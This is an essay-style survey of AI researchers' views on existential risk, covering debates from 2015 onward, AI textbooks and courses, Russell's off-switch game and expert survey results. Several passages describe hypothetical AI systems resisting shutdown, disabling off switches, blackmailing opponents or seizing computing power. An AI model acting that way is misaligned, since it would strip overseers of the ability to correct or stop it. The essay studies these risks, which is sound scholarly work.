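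The same four problems appear in Russell and colleagues' short-term and long-term priorities. For vehicles and weapons, control mostly means handing decisions back to a person at the right moment. For very capable systems, they raised the problem of instrumental convergence and called for research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off or reprogrammed. They also cited the AAAI panel, including its doubts about an intelligence explosion, to argue for more research.

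They justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance. Someone whose $300,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year can sensibly pay around $300 a year for insurance without expecting a fire. Similarly, they argued that a modest investment in safety is justified if there is merely a "non-negligible" chance that researchers will build machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They thought few researchers would confidently call that chance negligible, because eminent scientists had been badly wrong before. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from the atom as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

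The argument is sound up to a point, but unlike home insurance, which pays out after a fire, safety research may achieve nothing. Someone could accept that the danger is real and still doubt that anyone in 2015 knew enough to reduce it.

### Two kinds of doubt

Dietterich, by then AAAI's president, and Horvitz agreed with the letter but doubted the scenario that most people associated with Bostrom's book. In "Rise of Concerns About AI," published in *Communications of the ACM* in October 2015, they wrote that an intelligence explosion runs counter to what computer scientists know about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many problems, the work appears to grow so quickly that even an enormous increase in computing power brings only slightly larger cases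 within reach. If designing a better mind is a problem of this kind, an intelligence explosion would stall.

The limits described by complexity theory are a serious objection to runaway growth in machine intelligence, but a weaker objection to the possibility of machines far more capable than people. The limits apply to people too, and nothing in the theory implies that the highest possible ability is only slightly above ours. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that nobody had studied the matter formally in any depth, and that self-improvement might still produce "significant jumps" in ability.

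Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz were more concerned about systems that were not especially intelligent than about superintelligence. A program in charge of weapons or large parts of the financial markets could do great harm without careful human supervision. They urged computer scientists to concentrate on five nearer risks: software bugs, cyberattacks, systems that take instructions too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They thought many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence were versions of the problem of literal instructions, as when a passenger asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible and it drives at 125 miles an hour. They proposed that systems should reason about what people intend and ask when unsure. This would help with the car, but it would help less with a system that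 understood what people meant and had learned a different goal.

Dietterich and Horvitz still wanted research on loss of control, even if computer scientists "judge the risks to be very small and far in the future". Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, saw no point in working on it himself. In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted hundreds of years from now, he said, but it was not productive to work on that yet, and evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

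Ng's comparison contains two claims, one of which is that the danger is very distant. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more Chinese and English than a person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people do, and concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He may have been right about that, but a major new design came soon, in 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which today's leading language models are built on.

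The other claim, that nobody can usefully prepare, is the better objection to the insurance argument, because a problem can be important even if there is nothing to work on. But Mars is a poor comparison, because several companies were already trying to build general AI, while nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars. Russell and colleagues had also listed problems that researchers could start on, such as designing a simple program that does not resist being switched off. Ng's phrase "turning evil" also misdescribes their concern, since the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt has no malice.

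Ng repeated the remark about Mars at a conference in March 2016. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him as adding that he did not object to committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". He had already been on one, the panel that met at Asilomar in 2009, and AAAI's photograph of the meeting shows him with the other members.

### The One Hundred Year Study

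Horvitz had meanwhile set up a permanent successor to the AAAI panel. In 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a new panel would report every five years. His memo on the study's aims, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz 2014), listed loss of control among about 18 topics. He asked whether superintelligent systems could really threaten humanity and what might make that less likely. He also thought that delays in using helpful AI, for example in hospitals, would probably continue to matter more than the concerns some people had raised, and that anxiety about loss of control might itself slow research that would save lives.

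The first AI100 panel published its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), in September 2016. Its 17 authors, five of whom had served on the AAAI panel, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", in a passage that AI100 (2016) highlighted when presenting the report.

This applied only to "imminent" threats, though journalists could easily take it as a verdict on existential risk in general. The panel had set out to describe a typical North American city about fifteen years ahead, in areas such as transport, health care and entertainment. Someone who expected dangerous AI in 2060 could therefore have signed the report. Inverse quotes Etzioni, a co-author, as calling malevolent AI "a reasonable thing to think about" on a timescale of fifty to a hundred years.

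### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought that Bostrom had relied on the wrong experts. In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for researchers with long records of important work. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers from the 80 fellows who replied:

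| Answer | Share | Fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

This was a better sample of established researchers than Müller and Bostrom's, with a response rate of 41% and nearly three times as many replies as they got from the most-cited authors. Very few fellows expected superintelligence soon, and a quarter thought it would never come. That quarter rejected the first step of the argument for loss of control, at least for machines as capable as those Bostrom had in mind.

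But in *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, published in *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of the fellows were unworried. He reached that figure by adding together the last two rows of the table, because he treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell had received the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known advocates of concern among the unconcerned. Bostrom would not have fitted the headline either, because he was worried about the risk even though he thought the dates in his own poll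 were somewhat too early.

The fellows' predicted dates for superintelligence don't show how dangerous they thought it would be. A fellow who expected it in 2045 and gave it a 30% chance of destroying humanity would choose "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected it in 2400 and thought it would be harmless. Three quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. The poll is therefore consistent with an average risk across the 80 replies of anywhere from zero, if all of those fellows thought it would be harmless, to 75%, if all of them thought it would be fatal.

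Dafoe and Russell compared the reasoning to ignoring climate change because the worst effects are decades away. The urgency of a problem depends on both how far away it is and how long the solution will take. If making superintelligence safe requires thirty years of research and superintelligence is forty years away, the research has to begin within ten years. If it requires five, there is plenty of time, and people who start early may waste effort on designs that nobody ends up using. Etzioni could have argued that the risk was real but work on it could wait. To support that with a survey, he would have needed to ask how dangerous superintelligence would be and how long preparation would take.

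Dafoe and Russell also claimed that the two polls agreed, which is largely true of the dates. More than half of the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll put the date by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing more than 25 years ahead, and superintelligence would presumably come later. Dafoe and Russell reported that more than half of the same authors gave at least a 15% chance to a "bad" or "extremely bad" outcome. This is fair evidence that eminent researchers were not all complacent, but it comes from the same 29 people, and the figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance. The average for existential catastrophe alone was 8%.

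In a response printed below the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but maintained that his own poll had contributed unique data. He was right, provided the poll is treated as data on when superintelligence will arrive. By 2019 the magazine had given Etzioni's article a milder headline.

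The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Etzioni had signed the 2015 letter, and Dafoe and Russell did not say superintelligence was near. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* had made a similar point in 2015. It answered someone else's list of doubters with a list of eminent researchers who took the danger seriously, but warned that competing lists made the field look more divided than it was.

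### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar. Small groups of participants revised a draft set of principles for AI, and the organisers then surveyed everyone present on each version. According to the institute, the final list contained 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

Most of the principles concern research culture, ethics and values, but the last few deal with the long term. One is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, "there being no consensus". Another is to plan for and mitigate risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. A separate principle covers systems that recursively improve themselves. A 2023 California resolution, available on LegiScan, reproduces the principles.

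In 2009 AI researchers at Asilomar had proposed reassuring the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Opinion in the field did shift over the next eight years, and Selman had noticed it moving by the middle of the period, but comparing the two meetings makes the change look larger than it was. AAAI's president had chosen the people for the first meeting, and an organisation that exists to reduce existential risks had invited those at the second. The wording at the second meeting also made agreement easier, because a participant who thought the expected impact was close to zero could support planning "commensurate" with it and do almost nothing.

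## How AI textbooks and university courses have treated the risk

Twenty years before the 2015 open letter, Stuart Russell ended the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by asking students what would happen if AI succeeded. He wrote the book with Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research. It became the field's standard introduction, and more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, according to the author's note in Russell's *Human Compatible*. Over its four editions, discussion of the risk has moved from the last pages to the first chapter. Most other textbooks hardly discuss the risk, and a student can probably still finish a computer science degree without studying it.

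### Four editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*

| Edition | Where the risk appears | Space | What Russell and Norvig conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | The closing section, "What If We Do Succeed?" | About a page | Good and bad outcomes are both possible |
| 2003 | A list of six dangers in the next-to-last chapter | Part of a section of about four pages | Properly designed robots will probably serve people |
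| 2010 | A similar list in the same chapter, and brief mentions in chapter 1 | 3.5 pages out of more than 1,000 | Programs that can learn and alter themselves need safeguards |
| 2020 | Chapter 1, then parts of four later chapters | About three pages on risks and benefits, a shorter passage on objectives, and some technical material | Machines should be uncertain about what people want |

Russell took the question from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young critic confuses a panel of eminent literary theorists by asking what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell believed the leading figures in AI had given just as little thought to getting what they wanted. The 1995 section reached no firm conclusions, and in *Defining Intelligence* Russell recalls it as "a fairly balanced picture".

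In 2003 Russell and Norvig moved the main discussion to a chapter on philosophy, where they listed six possible dangers of AI and put the end of the human race last. They were fairly relaxed about this danger, and suggested that robots conquer the world in so many stories because they represent the unknown, as witches and ghosts once did. They argued that natural selection made people aggressive but machines need not be, and that a robot properly designed to adopt its owner's goals would probably be no threat. This answers the fear of malicious machines, as Arthur Samuel had done in 1960. It answers Norbert Wiener's worry about badly chosen goals less fully, because it assumes that the robot has been properly designed.

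The third edition kept the list but replaced a worry about privacy with one about misuse. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the new version, which in paraphrase runs:

1. the loss of jobs to automation
2. too much leisure, or too little
3. the loss of people's sense of being unique
4. the use of AI for undesirable ends
5. the loss of accountability
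6. the end of the human race

Russell and Norvig gave the first five dangers a paragraph or two each and the sixth three and a half pages. They considered three ways an AI system might bring the sixth about. One is that the system misjudges the situation, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't real and launches a counterattack that kills billions. Their remedy was ordinary good engineering, with enough checks that a single error cannot spread.

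Another risk is that people give the system the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone as soon as possible, since people would suffer even in paradise. Russell and Norvig replied that a robot could learn its goal from examples of human behaviour, which might avoid the pitfalls of writing one down. They also hoped that a robot clever enough to work out how to exterminate humanity would realise that nobody had meant it to. The second reply is weak, because understanding what people meant helps only if the machine's goal is to do what they meant. An accountant may know that legislators never intended a tax loophole and still use it.

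Russell and Norvig worried most that a system might learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. In discussing this, they quoted I. J. Good on the intelligence explosion but were sceptical of it. They argued that every earlier technology had eventually stopped growing exponentially, and that designing an ultraintelligent machine might be too hard a problem for any amount of computing power to solve. Dietterich and Horvitz made much the same argument five years later.

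But Russell and Norvig left the question open. They discussed a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk from outside academia, that designers should build in friendliness from the start. They argued that no fixed goal would be adequate, because a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. A machine that can revise its goals, however, might notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects, partly because insects have primitive brains, and then apply the same rule to people.

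They also retold Marvin Minsky's suggestion that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build bigger computers. AI has since helped to prove the hypothesis. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It shows that AI can help to solve a problem this hard without behaving like Minsky's program, so the danger he described doesn't follow from mathematical ability alone. It doesn't refute Minsky, because his imaginary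 program pursued a single goal without limit and could act freely in the world, whereas Alpöge describes guiding Claude's approach until near the end.

### The fourth edition and the standard model

Russell writes that at the time of the third edition, many people had begun to consider whether superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". By 2013 he had decided that it was possibly the most important question facing humanity. The 2020 edition reflects this change of mind. Russell and Norvig make the argument themselves in the opening chapter, whereas the third edition had largely surveyed other people's warnings.

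They criticise what they call the standard model, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Nearly all AI research has worked this way, as have neighbouring fields. Russell (2022) points out in *If We Succeed* that control engineers minimise costs and economists maximise utility. The model suits chess, because the rules define winning, but it suits self-driving cars much less well. The objective "reach the destination safely" is not enough, because every journey carries some risk and a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently it should brake.

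In the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig argue that researchers can fix a bad objective in the laboratory by resetting the system and trying again, but not once the system operates in the real world. They add that the more intelligent the system is, the worse the consequences of a wrong objective. Even a chess program would be dangerous if it could act beyond the board. It might blackmail its opponent or seize extra computing power, and neither would be a malfunction if winning were its only objective.

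Russell and Norvig make much of their argument through two comparisons. The "gorilla problem" is that gorillas have essentially no control over their own future, because humans, who descend from the same ancestors, became more intelligent than they are. If superhuman AI would put people in the same position, they write, perhaps researchers should stop and give up the benefits. The "King Midas problem" is getting exactly what one asked for, as Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Russell and Norvig would rather solve the King Midas problem and so avoid the gorilla problem. They reason that because people design AI systems, machines that took control would be the result of a design failure, which engineers can try to understand and prevent. This argument is more reassuring for programs that engineers write line by line than for neural networks, whose behaviour comes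 largely from training.

Russell puts the case more strongly in his 2022 essay. He argues that catastrophe would require only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly, even if the machine never became conscious or invented its own desires. He thinks the standard model makes such a future "almost inevitable". This claim is hard to accept in full. People give imperfect instructions to companies and officials all the time, usually without disaster, partly because those who carry them out have limited power and other concerns besides the instruction. Russell's conclusion depends on a machine with neither restraint, and one of the main disagreements among researchers is whether advanced AI will be like that.

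His alternative is a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out uncertain what they are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. A machine like this has reasons to ask permission, to avoid drastic actions and to let people correct it. The fourth edition develops the idea in several places:

- Chapter 16 covers the off switch.
- Chapter 18 covers "assistance games", in which a machine tries to help a person whose objective it does not fully know.
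- Chapter 22 covers methods for inferring preferences from observed choices.
- Chapter 27 covers two difficulties: people's choices are an unreliable guide to what they want, and their preferences may not be consistent, either within one person or across a group.

According to Pearson's promotional page for *Artificial Intelligence*, the book's basic definition of an AI system no longer assumes a fixed and known objective. Russell and Norvig admit that almost all of its technical material still reflects the standard model, which makes that assumption, because almost all research does. Students therefore spend most of the thousand pages after chapter 1 learning to use a framework that they were told in that chapter is probably wrong in the long run.

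### Why an uncertain machine might accept being switched off

The off-switch result comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote. The paper models a machine deciding whether to take some action. The machine can act at once, which represents disabling its off switch or otherwise bypassing human control. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off.

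Russell illustrates this with a hotel booking, which Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through in numbers. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It doesn't know how much she would like it, and treats every value from −40 (a terrible choice) to +60 (an excellent one) as equally likely. Its options are worth the following on average:

- **Book without asking:** 10, the midpoint between −40 and +60.
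- **Switch itself off:** 0.
- **Ask Alice:** 18. There is a 60% chance that the hotel is worth more than zero to her, in which case she agrees and the booking is worth 30 on average. There is a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. So the total is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Asking is worth 8 more than booking outright, because Alice's refusal removes every case in which the hotel would have been a mistake. An assistant already certain that the hotel was worth 10 to her would gain nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This advantage depends on the person's choice carrying information. If the machine treats the switch as something that goes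 off at random, waiting has no advantage over the better of the other two options.

The result also weakens as the machine grows more confident. If the assistant now thinks the value lies between −10 and +90, it is 90% sure Alice would want the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so asking gains only half a point.

Even a low error rate can eliminate a gain that small. Neth points out that the assistant might misunderstand the answer, for example because of a bad phone line. If it mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, 2% of the time, the expected value of asking falls from 40.5 to about 39.7. Booking outright is worth 40, so an assistant that maximises expected value will no longer ask. The break-even error rate is about 1.2%, compared with about 31% for the uncertain assistant in the first example.

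Alice's own mistakes have the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child a big red off switch, because the car has fairly good information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't. They show that a machine which is certain of its objective will defer only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result for people whose rationality is limited. The machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

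This is awkward for the proposal because a machine that learns from people should become more confident over time. That does little harm if its beliefs are right, but a machine that has become confident of something false will have little reason to defer in exactly the case where people most need the switch. The proof also assumes that the machine starts with sensible beliefs, which engineers could get wrong just as they could a fixed objective.

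Neth's more basic objection is that a machine might not value information at all. The proof assumes that the machine maximises expected value and is sure it will update its beliefs correctly. A cautious designer might prefer a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine can sometimes do better by avoiding evidence, because evidence can mislead. In many situations, updating beliefs exactly also takes more computation than any real computer can do. The proof assumes too that asking has no drawbacks, but in an emergency the delay could be harmful.

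It is also unclear how to apply any of this to today's AI. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer design obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. In 2022 Russell expected AI to swing back within a decade from pure deep learning towards systems built from separate, well-defined parts, which would have suited his proposal better. So far the field has moved further from such systems. Companies train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, which resembles learning preferences from behaviour. But in the usual method, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model rates highly. The language model is therefore still optimised for a fixed objective, although people now supply it indirectly.

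### Textbooks that say little

Few other general textbooks have followed Russell and Norvig in discussing the risk. Many students learned to build neural networks from *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, which does not discuss extinction or loss of control. *Deep Learning: Foundations and Concepts* (2024), by Christopher Bishop and Hugh Bishop, is similarly technical, although it appeared after the public debate about AI risk in 2023.

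Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto discuss the risk in the closing section of *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, so a badly chosen reward is an obvious hazard, and they cite Wiener and Nick Bostrom on wishes that come true too literally. They recommend care, but think the hazards are not completely different from those engineers have already managed in other uses of optimisation and control. They want to extend existing good practice rather than replace the framework, as Russell and Norvig propose.

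David Poole and Alan Mackworth also left the subject to the end in the second edition of their textbook, likewise titled *Artificial Intelligence*. In the closing chapter, *Retrospect and Prospect*, they discussed the future of AI and referred readers interested in its dangers to a 2009 paper by Mackworth and the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study. The third edition, from 2023, has a new chapter on AI's effects on society and shorter sections on the subject throughout.

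The last chapter of Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), on ethics, opens with value alignment, a term Prince takes from Russell. He explains that a system's objective may fail to capture what people want, and that the system may fail to learn even that objective. Most of the chapter covers other topics, including bias, transparency, surveillance and jobs.

These omissions don't show that the writers were unconcerned, since a book about how to train networks has little reason to discuss extinction. Bengio's case shows how little can be inferred from them. His textbook ignores the risk, and he publicly dismissed it around the time he was writing, but he has since become one of the best-known researchers warning about it. Goodfellow and Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, are among the contributing writers credited on the title page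 of the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, though that doesn't mean that either endorsed the book's first chapter.

These omissions affect what students learn. Someone who learned AI from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook could become an excellent engineer without ever encountering the argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI. This gap in teaching may help explain why few researchers know the safety literature's terms (see "Studies of why researchers disagree").

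### Textbooks about AI safety

Some newer textbooks focus on the risk. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement of May 2023. His textbook, *Introduction to AI safety, ethics, and society* (Hendrycks, 2025), begins with an overview of catastrophic risks and sorts them into four kinds: malicious use, competitive races that push companies and states to cut corners, accidents within organisations, and "rogue" AI that people cannot control. Later chapters cover the safety of a single AI system, lessons from industries that manage hazardous technology, and the behaviour of complex systems, and then ethics, collective action and government.

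Russell and Norvig treat the danger mainly as a flaw in how researchers define the machine's task, which a better mathematical framework might fix. In Hendrycks's view, even a perfect framework would leave much of the danger in place, because a company racing its competitors might not take the time to use it and a terrorist might not want to.

Another example is the *AI Safety Atlas*, a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety that includes Grey and Segerie's survey of AI risks as a chapter. These books are useful evidence of what people who work on AI safety think a newcomer should learn, but they provide little evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think, because someone who thought the subject unimportant would be unlikely to write one.

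### What universities require and teach

Most students study AI as part of a computer science degree. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI jointly issue widely used guidelines for these degrees. The current version, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (CS2023), replaced guidelines from 2013.

CS2023 does not appear to require existential risk as a subject in its own right. ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* (2024) defines three labels for the topics in CS2023. Every computer science graduate must know the "CS core" topics, "KA core" topics are recommended for students who go deeper into a knowledge area such as AI, and the rest are elective. The material on AI's effects on society includes fairness, explainability, privacy and human oversight. Oversight is the closest of these to loss of control, but a lecturer could teach it entirely through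 loan applications and medical diagnosis.

*Computer Science Curricula 2023 (CS2023)* is only advice. In it, Kumar and Raj present a flexible framework that lets each university build a curriculum around the areas it wants to emphasise. A university could follow it and either teach a whole course on superintelligence or leave the subject out.

General AI courses that cover the risk may give it very little time. In April 2022 the University of Illinois's introductory course covered it in a single lecture, the 39th, near the end of the course. The outline of that lecture, *Ethics of Autonomous AI* (Hasegawa-Johnson, 2022), lists five topics: jobs, safety, AI weapons, superintelligence and robot rights. Superintelligence had also been one item on Russell and Norvig's list.

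Since then, some leading universities have introduced whole courses on AI safety. In spring 2025 Peter Henderson taught a graduate course at Princeton called "AI Safety & Alignment". Joie Zhang recommends it, especially the sessions in which students debated research papers. That autumn Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, taught a course at Harvard that its head teaching assistant describes as the university's first on the subject. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard’s first AI safety course*, the teaching assistant urges other universities to start similar courses and shares materials to help them.

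In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), which 44 of the 65 students completed, the Harvard course received an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. These students had chosen to study AI safety, so their ratings don't show what other computer science students would think of the course. The rating also measures only how good they thought the course was, so a student who left it less worried about AI could still have given it full marks.

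Nobody seems to have counted systematically how many university AI courses cover existential risk. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) comes closest. In it, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen survey AI safety curricula around the world and describe their own course, which runs from the basics of machine learning to generative models and alignment. In Japan they found strong support from policymakers but relatively few courses that taught students both to build AI systems and to evaluate their safety systematically. They focus mostly on present-day risks, such as false answers, bias, and hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot. Counting courses with "AI safety" in the title would therefore overstate how many students learn about loss of control, and would also miss courses like the one at Illinois, where the subject took up part of one lecture.

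## Surveys of published AI researchers since 2016

The best evidence of what published AI researchers in general believe comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 under its lead researcher, Katja Grace. It is the source of the often-repeated claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously, but its percentages are much less reliable, partly because answers to questions like these can depend heavily on the wording.

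### How the survey works

AI Impacts selects researchers by recent publication rather than reputation. It lists everyone who published at certain leading venues in the previous year, looks for their email addresses and writes to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

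| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Replies | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |

Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues answered much as the others did, which eases the concern that widening the pool made the rounds hard to compare. Almost all the questions have also stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

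The invitation gives the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk, so that researchers worried about risk have no special reason to accept. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds. In 2023 AI Impacts first tried the survey on two small groups and offered only one of them $50. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. It also sent several reminders. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

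Most respondents see only some of the questions. In 2023, for example, each person forecast four of 39 tasks that AI might learn to do. Everyone who got far enough answered a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and then one of three randomly chosen versions of a question about extinction. This keeps the survey short and lets the organisers test their wording. If two large random groups answer two versions very differently, the wording is probably the reason.

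Because of this design, only about a quarter of respondents answered the version of the extinction question with a 100-year deadline. The rest received another version, but some readers have mistakenly concluded that they skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, compared with 73% in 2022.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in 2024. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, from around October 2025, Grace still described the results as "coming soon", and they do not seem to have appeared since. The newest ESPAI figures are therefore from October 2023 and predate many developments in AI.

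### What researchers said about extinction

In the general version of the question, respondents estimate how likely "future AI advances" are to cause human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disempowerment. Another version specifies the cause of that outcome as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last version adds "within the next 100 years" to the general one. The table gives the 2023 results, with the long-run question in the bottom row.

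| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Failure to control AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Any AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Researchers disagreed widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed the survey's public data and found that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

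The median in the second row, for a catastrophe caused by failure to control AI, is twice as high as the median for a catastrophe caused by AI in any way. This looks illogical, because the broader category includes the narrower one and must be at least as likely. Different people answered the two versions, however, so nobody contradicted themselves. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Psychologists have often found that people rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

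But the medians make the difference look bigger than it is. People tend to choose round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%. The median is therefore 10% when slightly more than half of a group says 10% or higher, but it can drop to 5% when slightly less than half does. Here, 51% and 47% of respondents said 10% or higher. Headlines reporting that researchers see a 10% chance of loss of control ending humanity, or a 5% total risk, would describe quite similar sets of answers.

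As in Müller and Bostrom's poll, respondents answer the long-run question by dividing 100% among five possible outcomes once HLMI exists. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This format may explain the lower mean, since people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes might assign less to the worst one.

This question is also the only one of the four that goes back to 2016, and the median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome has been 5% every time. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. ChatGPT came out between those two rounds, and researchers' forecast for HLMI became 13 years earlier. So they came to expect very capable machines much sooner without becoming more pessimistic about the effects. The median for "extremely good" had already fallen from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022,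 and it stayed at 10% in 2023.

### Worried optimists

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Of these respondents, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Dividing the field into optimists and doomers would therefore misdescribe a large part of it.

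Nor did researchers agree on what to do about the pace of AI. Grace and colleagues asked which speed of worldwide progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred speed | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower (35%). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed, but the surveys asked different questions of different groups, so the two results do not establish a trend (see "Surveys of what researchers worry about most and want done").

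Other questions bear on particular steps of the argument for loss of control. One concerned the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought this argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. However, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. Most researchers thus seem to take I. J. Good's idea seriously but expect it to happen more slowly than he did.

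Respondents were more doubtful about power-seeking, which step 3 of the argument depends on. Grace and colleagues listed 11 traits that at least some leading AI systems might have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one whose median answer was below an even chance. That answer still did not confidently rule it out, and respondents disagreed widely about all 11 traits.

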